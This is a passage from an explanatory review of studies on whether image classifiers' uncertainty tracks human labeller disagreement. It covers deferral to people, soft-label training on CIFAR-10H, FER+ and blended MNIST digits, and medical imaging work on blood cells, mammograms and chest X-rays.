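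AligNet moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together and pictures from different broad categories further apart, which resembles categorical perception. People's similarity ratings changed in a comparable way after they learned to tell two kinds of fish apart. But the distances between pictures do not determine where a category boundary lies.

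## Do models hesitate where people disagree?

Many systems let a model decide the cases it is sure about and send the rest to a person, an arrangement called *deferral*. For example, a program that reads medical scans might report every finding to which it gives a probability of at least 90% and leave the others to a doctor. Each deferred case takes someone's time. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* that models could save some of this time by being unsure about the same cases as people.

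Having a model defer to people on images it is unsure about can fail when its category boundary differs from theirs. Suppose people switch from "duck" to "rabbit" at 0.50 and a model switches more sharply at 0.40, like the two observers in the first section. At 0.50, people are evenly divided, but the model gives "rabbit" a probability of 95% and doesn't defer. It defers on images between about 0.33 and 0.47, which most people would call "duck".

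### Eight models and two sets of images

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested whether models are unsure about the images that people disagree about. They used two datasets in which several people had labelled each image. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 photographs, only 32 pixels wide, in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 labels for it, about 51 per image, from 2,571 people. FER+ contains small greyscale pictures of faces. Up to ten people labelled each face with one of eight emotions, such as fear or contempt.

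Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight networks from three families on separate training images with one label each. They then recorded, for each test image, whether all the people agreed on a label and whether all the networks did.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People divided, models unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People unanimous, models divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
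| People and models both divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

They are most concerned about the images in the second row. If a system refers a case to a person only when its models disagree, it will not refer any of these images.

### One slip among 51 votes

The 50.4% figure is much less alarming than it looks, because 51 people are far less likely to be unanimous than eight models. Suppose every image is perfectly clear, but each person and each model independently picks the wrong label 1% of the time. All 51 people will agree on 0.99⁵¹, or 60%, of the images, and all eight models will agree on 0.99⁸, or 92%. If people pick the wrong label 2% of the time, they will all agree on 36% of the images, almost exactly the observed share (35.7%).

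Some of the photographs are ambiguous, but most of those counted as dividing people drew very little disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi measured disagreement by the entropy of the votes, scaled from 0 (everyone agreed) to 1 (votes spread evenly over all the labels). One dissenting vote in 51 gives 0.04, and two give about 0.08. The average for CIFAR-10H was 0.075, and most images with any disagreement fell well below that, so many of them must have had only one dissenter.

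Deferring on these images would also have achieved little, because the models' unanimous label was wrong for only eight of the 5,044 photographs in the second row.

The FER+ figure is harder to dismiss as accidental slips. Ten people who each slip 1% of the time would all agree on 90% of clear images, but the people who labelled FER+ all agreed on only 28%. Slips alone would explain that only if each person slipped about 12% of the time. The average disagreement was 0.247, about what you get when two people in ten choose a different emotion from the rest. The models' unanimous answer differed from the reference label on 103 of the 1,195 faces in the second row, or 9%. The reference label is only the majority vote, so some of these "errors" may be answers that several people gave.

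### How closely does uncertainty follow disagreement?

Correlations are stronger evidence than counts of unanimous images because they reflect how divided people were and how unsure each model was. They also don't require 51 people to be as unanimous as eight models. For single models, the rank correlation between uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the uncertainty of all eight models gave slightly higher correlations than any single model, at 0.36 and 0.57.

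Slips still lower these correlations. On CIFAR-10H, over a third of the images have no disagreement and many more have one dissenting vote, so the ranking of the clear images is largely luck, and a second group of 51 people would not reproduce it. Singh and Pakrashi don't report how well one group's disagreement predicts another's, so the noise ceiling is unknown, and the correlation on CIFAR-10H probably makes the models look worse than they are.

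The models responded to ambiguity to some extent. On both datasets, they were about three times as likely to disagree with one another on images that divided people as on images that did not. On FER+, they also tended to split between the same pairs of emotions as people, such as sadness and a neutral expression.

Singh and Pakrashi also tested a 95% confidence threshold. The models' average confidence was above it on 84% of the CIFAR-10H images and 49% of the FER+ images. Human disagreement on these images averaged 0.057 for CIFAR-10H and 0.156 for FER+, and Singh and Pakrashi conclude that a threshold does little to remove ambiguous cases. But their averages imply that disagreement on the remaining images was about three times as high for CIFAR-10H (0.17) and twice as high for FER+ (0.33). The threshold therefore does help to separate out the contested images, though nearly a third of all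 the disagreement on FER+ was on images above it.

Mendes and colleagues had found similarly weak correlations between human disagreement and six estimates of a model's uncertainty. The highest were 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with added noise. On CIFAR-N, all six were close to zero, but that dataset has only a few labels per image, so labeling mistakes may hide much of the real disagreement. Most of the methods gave nearly the same result on each dataset, so a better way of estimating uncertainty from an ordinary network is unlikely to make the correlation much stronger.

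### Training on the votes

Ordinary training gives a network little reason to hesitate over an ambiguous image, because each image has one correct label. A *soft label* instead records the share of people who chose each category. The network then learns by minimising

loss = −Σ p(label) × log q(label)

Here p is the share of people who chose a label, q is the probability the network gives it, and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose 60% of people call an animal a cat and 40% call it a dog. If the training label is "cat", a network that gives "cat" 99% has a loss of 0.01 and a network that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51, so training pushes the network toward certainty. With the soft label, the losses are 1.85 and 0.67, and 60% gives the lowest loss.

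Peterson and colleagues created CIFAR-10H to train networks this way. They trained eight network designs on its images, once with soft labels and once with ordinary ones, and tested them on other photographs. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on photographs similar to the training images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar ones, which included zebras as examples of "horse". The probabilities improved more than the accuracy, with cross-entropy falling by 29% on the first group and 38% on the second, partly because the networks were much less confident when they were wrong.

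One network, VGG, learned something about which individual images divide people, so the benefit did not come only from making the labels less certain. When trained on ordinary labels, it had a cross-entropy of 0.54 against the human votes. This fell to 0.42 when every image in a category had the same averaged soft label, and to 0.34 when each image had a label based on its own votes.

A score of 0.34 is hard to judge without a human standard. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* gives 0.55 as the score when one group of people predicts another, and treats this as the best a model can be expected to achieve. VGG and other networks in the 2019 study got lower, and therefore better, scores, so 0.55 can't be the real limit. Cross-entropy heavily penalises a group if nobody in it chose a label that someone in the other group chose. A network can avoid this penalty by giving every label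 a small probability. The lowest possible score is the average entropy of the votes, which is about 0.17 before scaling, and VGG's score was still some way above that minimum.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They selected 1,103 CIFAR-10H images to cover a wide range of disagreement, so that clear images would not dominate the results. They trained small classifiers on top of DINOv2, using either the full votes (soft labels) or only the majority label. Accuracy was about 78% with both. The *KL divergence*, the part of the soft-label loss that would be zero if predictions matched the votes exactly, was 0.60 with majority labels and 0.41 with soft labels.

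That is a fall of 32%. The paper gives the same figure as the average over all three of its datasets, but its results for the two text datasets imply falls of only 13% and 16%. For the photographs, the correlation between the model's entropy and people's rose from 0.35 to 0.49, so even a classifier trained on human votes accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much people disagreed. Mendes and colleagues found a similar rise in correlation on the full CIFAR-10H dataset, from 0.22 to 0.34.

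### Human votes or a model's guesses?

Collecting many votes per image is expensive, so developers may prefer to get soft labels from another model. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) tested whether such labels are an adequate substitute for human votes. The study used ordinary handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and ambiguous digits that earlier researchers had made by blending two digits with an autoencoder. The labels for the blended digits came from a classifier's probabilities.

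The researchers asked 480 people to label a sample of ordinary and blended digits. For each image, a person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Most people disagreed with the original label on about 3% of the ordinary digits and 33% of the blended ones. This resembles the earlier finding that a digit on a network's boundary often looks clear to people.

Human votes may improve training both by showing which images are ambiguous and by correcting wrong labels. Earlier comparisons, including the 2019 study, did not separate these two benefits. To do so, Pavlovic and colleagues trained networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the human soft labels. The table shows the results for LeNet, a small CNN, on test images that people disagreed about, with the human labels as the reference.

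| Training labels | Ordinary digits: accuracy | Ordinary digits: KL divergence | Blended digits: accuracy | Blended digits: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 2.21 | 56% | 1.61 |
| Human majority | 74% | 1.66 | 61% | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 77% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.48 |

Correcting the labels did not improve LeNet's accuracy on the ordinary digits, but soft labels added 3 points. On the blended digits, correction and soft labels each added about 4 points. Soft labels had their largest effect on the predicted probabilities, cutting the KL divergence that remained after correction by roughly half or more. On images that people labelled unanimously, soft labels barely changed LeNet's KL divergence.

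The classifier's labels were a poor substitute for human ones. LeNet learned the classifier's labels easily, and on the blended digits that divided people it matched those labels 88% of the time but the human majority only 56% of the time. Late in training, another network that had learned from human soft labels was less confident about images that more people were unsure about, with a correlation of −0.72. The correlation was −0.10 when the network had learned from the classifier's labels instead.

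The experiment tested only one way of generating labels by machine, with small networks and simple images. A better model might match human uncertainty more closely.

The study used an average of six people per image, which suggests that soft labels can be collected with fewer people per image than CIFAR-10H used. However, each person judged all ten digits separately and could express doubt about any of them, so six people provided more information than six ordinary votes would.

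### Blood cells

Medical images are a more important test, because an error can harm a patient and experts often disagree about the right answer. Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues built CytoDiffusion, a diffusion classifier that sorts microscope images of blood cells into ten classes (*Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). The experts who labelled the images also rated their own confidence as high, moderate, low or none.

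The researchers fitted psychometric functions to the answers that the model and six experts gave on 1,000 test images. These curves plot the share of correct answers against the model's confidence about an image. The share starts at 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Curves used to find a category boundary instead have a horizontal axis that shows how far an image lies between two types of cell.

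An expert's answer counted as correct if it matched the expert consensus. The curve for a representative expert rose with CytoDiffusion's confidence, so the model tended to be less confident on images where this expert disagreed with the consensus. This curve also fitted better than one based on the experts' average confidence.

Deltadahl and colleagues conclude that the model's uncertainty estimates are better than the experts'. The difference may be partly due to the scales, because the experts had only four levels of confidence, while the model's score could take any value and so could rank the images more finely. The curves also combine all ten classes, so they can't show whether the model and the experts switch from one cell type to another at the same point.

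The researchers propose that laboratories automatically process the cases where the model is confident and send the rest to an expert. They did not measure how many errors such a system would make. Their comparison with an ordinary vision transformer shows one way it could fail. The transformer's accuracy did not rise steadily with its confidence among its most confident predictions, which are the cases the system would handle without an expert.

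A cell may also need an expert's review because its type was missing from the model's training images. In another experiment, the researchers excluded blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia, from the training images. CytoDiffusion flagged 90.5% of blasts as abnormal, while the vision transformer flagged only 28.1%. Detecting unfamiliar cell types is a separate skill from hesitating where experts disagree, since experts might all immediately recognise a cell type that is new to the model.

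### Other medical images

Models for some other medical tasks also become less certain as experts disagree more. In *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025), a model's average entropy rose with the number of pathologists who dissented from a diagnosis. In *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026), models that outline structures in an image were most uncertain at the pixels where experts disagreed about what to include. These are trends in group averages, which can be clear even if a model's uncertainty is a poor predictor of expert disagreement on any single case.

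Radiologists grade breast masses on the BI-RADS scale, in which category 5 means that cancer is highly likely. *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025) used a model's uncertainty to assign these grades. The model agreed well with a radiologist on the clear cases, malignant masses in category 5, but the two gave different grades in many other, more doubtful cases. Radiologists also vary considerably in how they grade masses, so a comparison with one radiologist can't show how much of the mismatch is due to model error.

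Disagreement among experts can also make a weak model look as good as a doctor. Five radiologists independently judged whether each of nine conditions was present in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, and the majority answer became the reference. Earlier studies had reported expert-level performance because a model scored 0.60 and radiologists 0.62 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed findings and false alarms. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that averaging over all the X-rays is misleading.

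This can mislead because doubtful cases pull the scores of good and bad readers together. Suppose each radiologist has a 60% chance of seeing a condition in a particular X-ray. Another equally skilled radiologist will then give the more common answer only 60% of the time, while a coin flip will give it 50% of the time. On an X-ray that every radiologist reads the same way, the radiologist will give that answer 100% of the time and the coin flip still 50%. The paper separates the X-rays by how strongly the five radiologists agreed, so a model's failures on clear cases stay visible.

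The same arithmetic limits deferral. If a model correctly defers on an X-ray that splits radiologists 60 to 40, the radiologist who receives it will decide by their own category boundary, and a colleague might well have decided otherwise. Asking several radiologists would at least reveal the disagreement. Experts can also help by stating how unsure they are. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), models that used this information were better at detecting their own errors than models that relied on their own uncertainty alone.

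These medical studies compare uncertainty, grades or accuracy, so they don't show whether representational alignment predicts agreement on doubtful cases. The closest evidence is still AligNet's match to human uncertainty, but AligNet used pictures of everyday things. A network could learn to group those pictures as people do without learning which X-rays radiologists disagree about.
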